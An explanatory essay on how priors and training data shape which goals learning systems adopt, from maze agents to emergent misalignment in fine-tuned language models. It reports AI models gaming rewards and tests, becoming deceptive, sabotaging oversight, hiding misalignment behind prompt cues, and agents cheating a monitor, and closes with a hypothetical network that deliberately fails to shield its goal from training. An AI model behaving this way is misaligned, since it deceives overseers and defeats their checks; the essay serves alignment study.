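The claim that good generalisation requires an accurate prior has a clear meaning for performance on the training distribution. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a broad class of PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the prior spreads its weight across levels of training loss. The guarantee improves as the prior gives more weight to models with low loss.

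They also calculate a minimum weight that a given guarantee requires. For Catoni's bound to guarantee an error rate of 1.5% with 96.5% confidence on MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the prior must give a weight of more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to models with a training error below 1.65%. A prior that guesses every label at random gives those models less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even a prior that sorts the images into 20 correct groups, and only has to guess which digit each group shows, gives them about 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰. A prior that meets this requirement therefore already contains a great deal of information about the task.

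This kind of accuracy is not enough to ensure that a model learns the intended goal. Two priors can give the same total weight to policies with a low training loss, even if one concentrates that weight on policies that go to the coin and the other on policies that run right. The theorem from Picard-Weibel and colleagues gives the same guarantee for both priors.

For goals, accuracy has to be a comparison between the intended goal and its rivals. If the labels contain no errors, the probability of the intended goal after training is

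$$P(I\mid D)=\frac{P(I)}{P(I)+\sum_j P(X_j)},$$

where the sum runs over all the rival goals that still fit the data. A prior that gives the intended goal a weight of only 2⁻³⁰ is accurate enough if the remaining rivals together have 2⁻⁴⁰, because the intended goal then has a probability of 99.9%. A prior that gives it a weight of one in eight is poor if the remaining rivals have one in two, since its probability is then only 20%. More varied data can repair a poor prior by removing rivals from the sum.

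A prior that prefers simplicity favours the intended goal only when that goal is simpler than the others that fit the training data. If the intended goal has many exceptions and the data also fit a short rule without them, the prior favours the short rule. A prior that prefers models that run quickly would rank the goals differently.

### Why training may favour simple solutions

A network has a bias towards simple functions even if its designers treat all parameter settings alike. For example, suppose a very small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0. If each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Of these, 12 produce a network that always answers "no" and 4 produce one that always answers "yes". The other 11 each produce a different function, such as "yes if both inputs are 1". A prior that treats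 parameter settings equally therefore gives the two constant functions a weight of 59%, compared with 12.5% under a prior that treats all 16 possible functions of the inputs equally.

Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in 2019 that deep networks have a strong bias of this kind and that it helps to explain why they generalise. Chris Mingard and colleagues later argued that gradient descent finds functions with roughly the probabilities that such a prior would give them. Langosco and colleagues cite the 2019 work when they predict that models will learn proxies based on simple features. PAC-Bayes bounds provide related evidence. Picard-Weibel and colleagues describe a prior that Lotfi and colleagues designed without using the training data, and which favours networks that a computer can compress into a short file. This prior produced strong guarantees for deep networks, which would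 have been impossible unless many compressible networks had low training loss.

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, adds that a simple solution can win even when it fits the data worse. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to goals. They compare two regions of a network's parameter space. Region U surrounds a simple solution that the designers do not want, and region V surrounds a complicated solution that they do. After n examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the theory gives the log of the posterior odds as

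$$\ln\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)}\approx(\lambda_V-\lambda_U)\ln n-(\ell_U-\ell_V)\,n.$$

Here ℓ is a solution's average loss per training example, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. The coefficient is low when the solution lies in a broad basin, where many nearby parameter settings do almost as well, and high when the basin is narrow.

The first term favours the simple solution and the second favours the one that fits better. Since n grows faster than ln n, the better fit eventually wins, but this may take many examples. Suppose that λ is 10 lower for the simple solution and that its loss is 0.01 higher. After 1,000 examples, the log odds are about 59 in favour of the simple solution, and they reach zero only at about 9,100 examples. If the difference in loss is 0.001, perhaps because distinguishing examples are ten times rarer, they reach zero at about 117,000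 examples.

If the two solutions fit equally well, the formula's second term is zero, but the first still grows with the number of examples. Going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 multiplies the odds on the simple solution by 10¹⁰, although none of the new examples distinguishes the goals. Such data could not change the odds in the 20-bit calculation, which compared two single models. The formula compares regions, each containing many settings that behave almost alike. Each new example reduces the weight of settings that fit slightly worse than the best one, and a narrow basin loses more of its weight this way than a broad one.

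Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect this to be a problem for designers who want a model to follow a complicated set of values. Thousands of pages of specifications may single out one best way of behaving, but a shortcut that is much simpler to represent may still comply with them on most training inputs. They add that developers who compress a finished model to run on a phone or a robot will tend to trade performance for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

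The mathematics applies to Bayesian learners, and its extension to gradient descent is a hypothesis. The paper's main support for this hypothesis is Carroll and colleagues' study of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks had to infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. During training they first approached a simpler solution that generalised, then moved to a more complicated one that memorised the training tasks. This order matches the theory, with training steps in place of the Bayesian learner's examples. The study also shows that the simpler solution can be the one designers want.

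### The yellow gem and the red line

In a theoretical example, we can assume that a goal takes 20 bits to specify. For a real agent, researchers have to measure which goal it learns when several would earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in a maze. Both "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" fitted this training perfectly. They then put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there).

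The original test may not show that such agents prefer colour to shape, because in some of the mazes the gem may have been the only object the agent could see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to check for this preference. They found that the software in the original test shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent received it, which made lines disappear about 50% of the time and gems only about 20%.

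The researchers built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, a number that determines the network's initial parameters and which mazes it trains on. Most of the agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, although several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem.

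The way the agents receive colour explains their choices. A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either and earn the same reward. Given a red line and a yellow gem, an agent that relies on the green channel will go to the gem, because a red line on a black background does not appear in that channel. If the line is green instead, this agent can see both objects and may choose the line for its shape, while an agent that relies on the red channel can see only the gem.

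To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their choices in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channel is a large part of the explanation but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned to recognise the line's shape.

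These results make it harder to list the rival goals in advance. A designer might think of "yellow things" and "diagonal lines", but probably not of "things with a high value in the green channel". They also show that a prior only makes some goals more likely than others. In another experiment, with 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. A developer who tests one model and then retrains it with a new seed therefore cannot assume that the second model has the same goal.

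### Preferences across many training histories

Brown and Young measured preferences more systematically in the experiments with coloured shapes mentioned earlier. Their training objects came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings), and each stage of training lasted 3 million steps. Besides the 108 agents trained on one object or on two in turn, they trained 190 others in different ways, many with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The 276 test pairs came from 24 objects, including green ones and two new shapes.

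The researchers scored objects by assuming that an agent's choices are coherent, in the sense that the difference between two objects' scores determines the odds of choosing one over the other. Then an agent that chooses A over B three times in four and B over C two times in three must choose A over C six times in seven. Nothing in the training reward required this consistency. The scores were still 89.73% accurate on new pairs, with near ties left out, which is good evidence that the agents had something like stable preferences among objects they had never had to choose between.

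Shape generally mattered more than colour, but there were exceptions. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond had a strong preference for red things and only a weak one for diamonds.

Agents trained on one object and then another kept their early goals whether or not the two objects shared a feature. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, and also valued crosses. Overall, the two-stage agents valued features that appeared only in the first object much more than comparable agents that never trained on those features did. The prior for the second stage therefore included what the agent had learned in the first.

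### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. An object's features form a list φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for the other eight features. The agent's value for the object is

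$$v(\phi)=\phi\cdot Sw,$$

where S is a table of fitted numbers that controls how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects others. The model gives the agent a probability of eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ) of reaching an object that is alone in a maze.

For each stage of training, the method adjusts w step by step to make the agent more likely to reach the rewarded object. A second term in the formula favours some randomness, so the value stops rising at a fixed level instead of growing without limit. The next stage starts from the w that the previous one produced, which is how the model accounts for the persistence of early goals. If w starts at zero, training on an object φ gives another object φ′ a value in proportion to

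$$\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\mathsf T}\phi}{\phi\cdot SS^{\mathsf T}\phi}.$$

This is a measure of similarity, like those in the stapler example, but the researchers estimated it from the agents' behaviour. With the fitted numbers, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring only 25%, so shape matters more. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond 42% of the red diamond's value and a red ring 47%, so colour matters slightly more. The formula reproduces both the general rule and the exception.

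When the researchers fitted the method to all 298 agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object for 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% on a measure that ignores episodes in which the agent reached neither object. These figures probably overstate how well the method would predict new agents, because the researchers tested it on the same agents they had used to fit it. They also tested it on unfamiliar training histories by calculating how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones. Lower numbers in the table mean better predictions.

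| Method | Fitted to three quarters of the histories, tested on the rest | Fitted to one-stage training, tested on two-stage | Fitted without unrewarded objects, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

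The second test is the most impressive, because the method predicted the effects of two-stage training without having seen any examples of it. Leaving out the first stage made the predictions much worse. Ignoring the order of the stages made little difference overall, so order affects particular agents more than it affects the average.

The shape preference that Brown and Young found seems to contradict the colour preference in the yellow gem test. Both sets of agents used convolutional networks, which earlier research had found tend to classify objects by shape. A designer who relied on that research would have expected the agent in the yellow gem test to choose the red line.

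Several differences might explain the contrast. Brown and Young's red and blue objects each used one colour channel, while yellow used two. The original gem test sometimes hid the line, and the two studies used different network designs. The yellow gem result also came from a single pair of objects, and Brown and Young's own agents did not all favour shape. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

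The contrast suggests that "networks prefer shape" and "networks prefer colour" are both too general to predict an agent's goal. How simple a feature is for a network depends on how the network receives it, and a change that looks trivial to a person, such as a different shade or a smaller image, can alter the result. Measurements are more useful when they come from the same inputs, network design and training method as the system in question. A designer could train small agents in that setting, with several random seeds each, and observe which of the possible goals they learn. Brown and Young used one seed per training history, so they could not measure how much their agents' preferences would vary on retraining.

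Even this approach depends on knowing which features to test. Latent policy gradients drew on about 82,000 measurements of preferences between objects whose colours and shapes the researchers had chosen. The researchers could build a maze to compare every pair of objects, but it is seldom possible to test every pair of goals for a system that acts in the wider world.

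## How fine-tuned language models generalise

The maze agents that Brown and Young trained carried some of their early goals into a second stage of training. Language models are also trained in stages, on a much larger scale. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples or rewards, for instance to turn it into a helpful assistant. What the network learned in pretraining becomes part of the prior for fine-tuning.

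To predict text well, a network has to learn how different kinds of people write and which traits tend to occur together. A character in a story who gives reckless medical advice, for example, may also lie and break the law. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) suggests that pretraining teaches a model many such characters, or personas, and that fine-tuning strengthens the ones that make the training examples more probable. The model then shows the persona's other traits, including some that never appeared in the examples.

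Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how fine-tuned models generalise. Suppose the fine-tuning examples contain computer code with hidden security flaws that nobody asked for, and consider three possible authors. A helpful assistant has a prior probability of 98.9% but would write such code only 1% of the time. A character who is malicious in everything has a prior probability of 1%, an assistant who is malicious only when writing code has 0.1%, and both would write flawed code half the time. After five examples, the wholly malicious character has a probability of 91% and the assistant who is malicious only in code has 9%. More examples of the same kind would leave that ratio at ten to one, because both are equally likely to write them.

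These numbers are invented, and the real ratio depends on pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites an analysis by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment in a single task. If they are right, the prior does favour the broad trait.

### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this kind of generalisation by accident and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security vulnerabilities the user had not requested and was not warned about. When asked questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), give the rate of misaligned answers in the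 2025 study as 20%, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user had a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in their tests. The teaching control is more informative because its answers were identical to those that had caused the misalignment. The researchers' explanation is that a reader can account for the code in the teaching examples without assuming that its author is malicious. In the three-author calculation, a helpful assistant would also write flawed code if a teacher requested it, so the examples would no longer count against that assistant.

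Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Both obviously wrong and subtly wrong advice caused broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It also appeared when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training drew on the model's existing representation of the broad trait.

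More recent studies have replicated emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 16.67% to 35.00% across several models and subjects after fine-tuning on bad examples, whereas fine-tuning on good examples rarely led to misaligned answers. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect holds across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including methods that adjust only a tiny part of the network, but its explanation is still contested. None of these figures is a reliable estimate for a current system, because GPT-4o is no longer a leading model and the rates vary a good deal with the data and the questions.

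### Reward hacking

Researchers made the dataset of insecure code for the purpose. Developers can also teach bad behaviour by accident, when reinforcement learning rewards a model for exploiting a flaw in the scoring, known as reward hacking. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results without solving the problem.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied the effects of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using a realistic version of the reinforcement learning that Anthropic applies to its Claude models. Models that learned to hack their rewards also became misaligned in other ways. The researchers then gave these models standard safety training based on human feedback, with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misalignment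 disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. The safety training evidently taught the models how to behave in conversation without eliminating their misalignment elsewhere.

In an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model that had learned to hack real coding tasks gave no malicious or illegal answers to their 44 standard questions, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This result may be milder than that of MacDiarmid and colleagues partly because the latter also tested for misalignment on agentic tasks, where it was most persistent.

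*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated the broader finding in an open-source training environment, with four or five training runs per setting. Hacking increased misalignment, and making the environment robust to hacks reduced it. Correcting the feedback therefore improves behaviour well beyond the tasks it covered.

### Broad changes from harmless examples

Betley and colleagues later found that the individual examples need not be harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. These questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format, and they were mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples that did not use it. The resulting model behaved normally until a prompt asked for the unusual format. It then acted like Hitler and became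 broadly misaligned. In a 2026 repetition by Dubiński and colleagues, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions.

Many people like Wagner, but very few fit all 90 answers. If each answer fitted one person in ten, independently of the others, six answers together would fit only one person in a million. The 90 answers are enough to identify the man, and the model fills in the rest of his character from what it learned in pretraining.

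Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced misalignment with even more innocent data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned on unrelated questions, while a control model trained to express popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow treats the odd answers as a sign of malicious intent. Another possibility is that people who profess such tastes in the pretraining text are often joking or trying to provoke. In either case, a designer who checked the examples one by one would have found none to remove.

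### A feature that controls the shift

To see how fine-tuning on bad advice changes a model internally, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed pretraining text. They then compared how active each feature was before and after the fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 of the 2.1 million features whose activity had increased most.

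The researchers then tested whether these features cause misalignment by raising each one in the original GPT-4o and lowering it in the misaligned models. Ten features had strong effects in both directions. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original model give misaligned answers, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the misaligned models. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

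The feature was also a more sensitive measure than the models' answers. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. Developers could therefore use it as an early warning, at least for a kind of misalignment they already know how to measure.

Later studies support the view that the trait exists before the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a persona representation before any harmful fine-tuning and compares interventions on it with matched random controls. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning can predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects that persona explanations rest on complicated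 and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It instead investigates how similar the base model's representations of the training data are to its representations of the test questions. This is still an account of the prior, but it is closer to the similarity measure in the stapler example than to a choice among characters.

### Inoculation prompting

If broad misalignment arises because a malicious character best explains the training examples, developers might prevent it by supplying another explanation for them. Inoculation prompting does this.

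1. Identify the unwanted trait in the training examples.
2. Add an instruction to the examples that asks for this trait, and leave the answers unchanged.
3. Fine-tune the model on the altered examples.
4. Remove the instruction when people use the model.

In the three-author calculation, if the instruction makes the helpful assistant write flawed code half the time, like the other two authors, the examples fit all three equally well and the probability of the helpful assistant stays at 98.9%. Tan and colleagues describe the same idea in terms of gradient descent. They say the instruction makes the answers more probable under the model, which reduces the pressure to change its general behaviour during training.

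Their simplest test used maths questions with answers in Spanish and capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect. The researchers then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. This almost eliminated the broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The instruction's content mattered, since a similar-looking one that did not mention flaws in the code gave no protection.

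Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four other settings. In one, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on programs that passed the visible test by cheating. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs after fine-tuning than before, presumably because it had learned to follow instructions and write valid code without adopting the cheating.

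The wording can matter a great deal. In a task about agreeing with the user, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution were correct. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instructions that most strongly produce the unwanted behaviour in the model before it is fine-tuned. In four of the five cases they examined, how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour correlated with how much protection it gave, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the model had not learned to follow instructions, so no prompt produced the behaviour and the rule could not be used to choose one.

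MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude. *Shallow Beliefs* replicated the benefit in 2026. It also tested replacing the prompt with further training on synthetic documents, which were meant to give the model a belief that would protect it in the same way. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had acquired the belief, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned.

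### Misalignment behind a cue

Inoculation can also leave a model misaligned in situations that resemble its training. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten almost never claimed to be Hitler without a special instruction, but did so nearly every time when given the training instruction. Some did so even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". In inoculated models trained on insecure code, even the instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to misaligned answers, although it didn't in the original GPT-4.1.

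The teaching control from the first experiment shows the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it and confirmed that the model was almost never misaligned on the standard questions. But when they wrapped those questions in text about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the model in the original study, the figure was 0.3%, so the explanation in a prompt may protect one model better than another.

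Two other common remedies have this problem. One is mixing the bad examples with ordinary ones. After such training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when told to format its answers as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on 20% insecure code and 25.0% after training on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rates with the same instruction were 31.2% and 43.3%.

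The calculation with three authors suggests why. Suppose that the wholly malicious character would give a good answer to an ordinary chat question half the time, and that the assistant with malicious code would always do so. Each ordinary example then halves the odds on the wholly malicious character relative to the assistant with malicious code. Ten examples turn odds of ten to one in favour of the wholly malicious character into about a hundred to one in favour of the assistant with malicious code. Given the cue, however, the real models also give misaligned answers on subjects other than code, so the cue brings back a broad persona.

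The other remedy is to train on good examples afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that 35 training steps on secure code reduced the misalignment of their insecure-code model to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues used far more data, 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, and also reached a rate close to zero on the standard questions. With the coding cue, however, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time. This is a large improvement on the original model, but a test without the cue would have missed the remaining misalignment.

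Dubiński and colleagues offer several possible reasons why inoculation worked better in Anthropic's reinforcement learning than in their own experiments. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it generated while following the inoculation prompt, so training has less to change. When they approximated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately false answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt produced misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including the written reasoning behind the answers also helped: in a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% with the reasoning and 18.4% in a baseline without it. They also suspect that inoculation works less well when pretraining has tied a behaviour more closely to malice, and reward hacking may be a milder case than Nazi views. None of these experiments used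 reinforcement learning, so the comparison is indirect.

### Which of these cases are goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense requires correct feedback in training. The insecure code and the bad advice do not meet this condition, because the examples demonstrated behaviour that a developer would not want. Reward hacking does not meet it either, because the reward favoured cheating. But these experiments still give evidence about priors. The models came to praise Nazis after incorrect feedback about code or car repairs, and since none of that feedback concerned Nazis, something else must explain the praise.

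The teaching control, the unpopular tastes and the Hitler data are closer to the strict definition. Writing flawed code for a teacher who requests it is acceptable, and none of the 90 biographical answers was harmful in itself. Someone who wanted a model to give only those answers and otherwise act as an ordinary assistant could fairly say that the feedback was correct. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires the model's new behaviour to be consistent with some other goal. A model that gives misaligned answers 7% or 11% of the time has changed in character, but it does not steadily pursue an identifiable goal.

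The best example is one of the four settings that Wichers and colleagues studied, though they do not describe it in these terms. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model, on problems about greatest common divisors. In every training example, the user proposed a correct solution, and the model learned to praise the user, confirm the solution and then work through the problem. The training data therefore fit both "confirm solutions that are correct" and "confirm whatever the user proposes". When users later proposed wrong solutions, the model tended to confirm those too, although it could solve such problems when the user proposed nothing. If the designers wanted honest verdicts, the model had learned to agree with users instead, even though every verdict in the training data was honest.

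In another setting with the same structure, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They used genuine ratings but selected the reviews so that those mentioning ambience always scored 3 or 4 and the others always scored 2 or less. The model's accuracy dropped on reviews with the opposite pattern. This fits Shah and colleagues' definition, although a rule for rating reviews is a goal only in a weak sense. Gopher's unnecessary questions also fit the definition, but it is uncertain whether InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting does.

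All of these cases are small, and in the two from 2025 the researchers deliberately made the data one-sided. The remedy that worked in the mazes, training on data without the ambiguity, is available in both. Wichers and colleagues trained one comparison model on examples that included corrections of mistaken users, and another on data with no link between ambience and ratings. Inoculation also helped in both settings, but to write the prompt the researchers had to know which rival goal the data left open.

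### Whether good traits also spread

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tests whether a few good examples can bring out a broadly good character in a model, much as a few bad ones may bring out a bad character. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on answers that followed a written set of ethical principles, leaving out all examples from one category of safety problem. The model still became significantly safer in that category. The researchers also compared several ethical perspectives as the basis for the principles, and found that their ranking in familiar situations could differ significantly from their ranking in less familiar ones. A developer who chose the principles that worked best on the training categories might therefore choose the wrong ones for use elsewhere.

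Wang and colleagues had found something similar when repairing a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. After 35 steps of training on correct health advice, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time. It was still more likely to write insecure code than a model repaired with secure code, so the health advice had restored its general character more fully than its coding.

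Another possibility is to improve the prior itself. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) mentions a proposal to include examples of admirable AI systems in the training data, so that a model has a better character to draw on. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied this kind of change and found that what a model read in pretraining affected how well it behaved at first. But all four models tested became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports. Their misaligned answers were then about equally extreme, so a good prior made little difference once the fine-tuning data supported a bad character.

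### Automated researchers

Finding training data that improves a model's behaviour beyond the examples takes many attempts, which AI systems can now make. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception, excessive agreement with users and reward hacking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and used the resulting score to plan its next attempt.

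The score combined three to five benchmarks for each failure. For a benchmark with a maximum score of 1, the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}.$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore counts as 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they could not succeed by fixing only one symptom. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced general abilities.

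For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost all did well in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. When an agent optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. As in the mazes, training data or tests that vary in the relevant ways rule out methods that only appear to work.

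Chen and colleagues also collected ideas on seven of the failures from 28 experienced human researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods, and because the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is likely to be too high.

In a more realistic trial, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose the examples, so the result is weaker evidence of generalisation than the tests with unseen benchmarks. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive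 reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, an agent copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

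All ten failures had names and benchmarks before the work began, much as a designer might list a rival goal before choosing data to rule it out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns about research without such checks. If neither people nor AI systems can reliably judge the results, automated researchers may produce a convincing case that a model is safe, with errors that nobody notices.

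## Whether accurate priors and diverse data are enough

Gillen claimed that learning generalises well exactly when the prior is accurate and the data are diverse. A commenter on his post objected that training could still produce a deceptive agent that keeps its own goal to the end, because training data are finite and the search for a good model is imperfect. Gillen answered that his claim was technically still correct, because by "prior" he meant every part of the training procedure that favours some models over others. Under that definition, a procedure that tends to produce deceptive models has an inaccurate prior. He also admitted that he had relied too heavily on learning theory, which works well only until a model can manipulate the process that selects it.

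### Two readings of the claim

Gillen's definition protects the claim from counterexamples but removes most of its content. Suppose an ideal Bayesian learner, given the training data, would assign the intended goal a probability of 99% and a proxy goal 1%, but gradient descent gets stuck on the proxy from 40% of its random starting points. Gillen's broad definition includes this tendency to get stuck in the prior, so the prior is inaccurate and the failures are consistent with the claim. But any failure on diverse data would be consistent with it. A designer therefore cannot use the claim to recognise an inaccurate prior before it produces a bad model.

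On a narrower reading, the prior is only the weight that an ideal learner would give each model before seeing the data. The claim is then informative but false. In the example, this prior and the data are enough to single out the intended goal, but training still fails 40% of the time because of how it searches.

The words "if and only if" are also too strong. Good generalisation does not always require both an accurate prior and diverse data, because each can partly replace the other. If the CoinRun agent's prior had strongly favoured coins over places, the agent would have learned to collect coins even though the coin never moved. When the data cover every situation, the prior matters little. Designers have more reason to care whether the two together are enough.

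### When the search goes wrong

In the 2021 discussion under Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Wentworth held that imperfect search is the only danger left once the objective, data and prior are correct. This position in effect corrects the narrow reading.

He illustrated this with Dr Nefarious, an imaginary villain who knows that a model will predict his actions and that people will act on the prediction. If the model predicts him accurately, he controls part of what its users read and can choose his actions to manipulate them. If the prediction has no connection with what he will do, it is useless. Wentworth blamed the specification for this, although it looks like the fault of a malign agent inside the model. He argued that the designers had not worked out what they wanted the model to do in such a case, and that even a perfect search would return a model with this weakness.

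House mice can carry a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype, which is a real example of something exploiting a search, in this case natural selection. A male with one copy may pass it to 90% or more of his offspring, instead of the usual half, because it disables the sperm that lack it. Many mice with two copies die before birth, and the surviving males are sterile. The t haplotype spreads by interfering with inheritance, the mechanism through which natural selection works, even though it harms the mice.

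In theory, a network could exploit gradient descent in a similar way. Suppose it checks its own goal and deliberately performs badly whenever that goal has changed slightly. Every small change to the goal then lowers the training score, so gradient descent keeps the goal as it is, even if a very different goal would score higher. It is unclear how a network would acquire such a mechanism, since gradient descent also adjusts the parameters that do the checking, and deliberate failures lower the training score.

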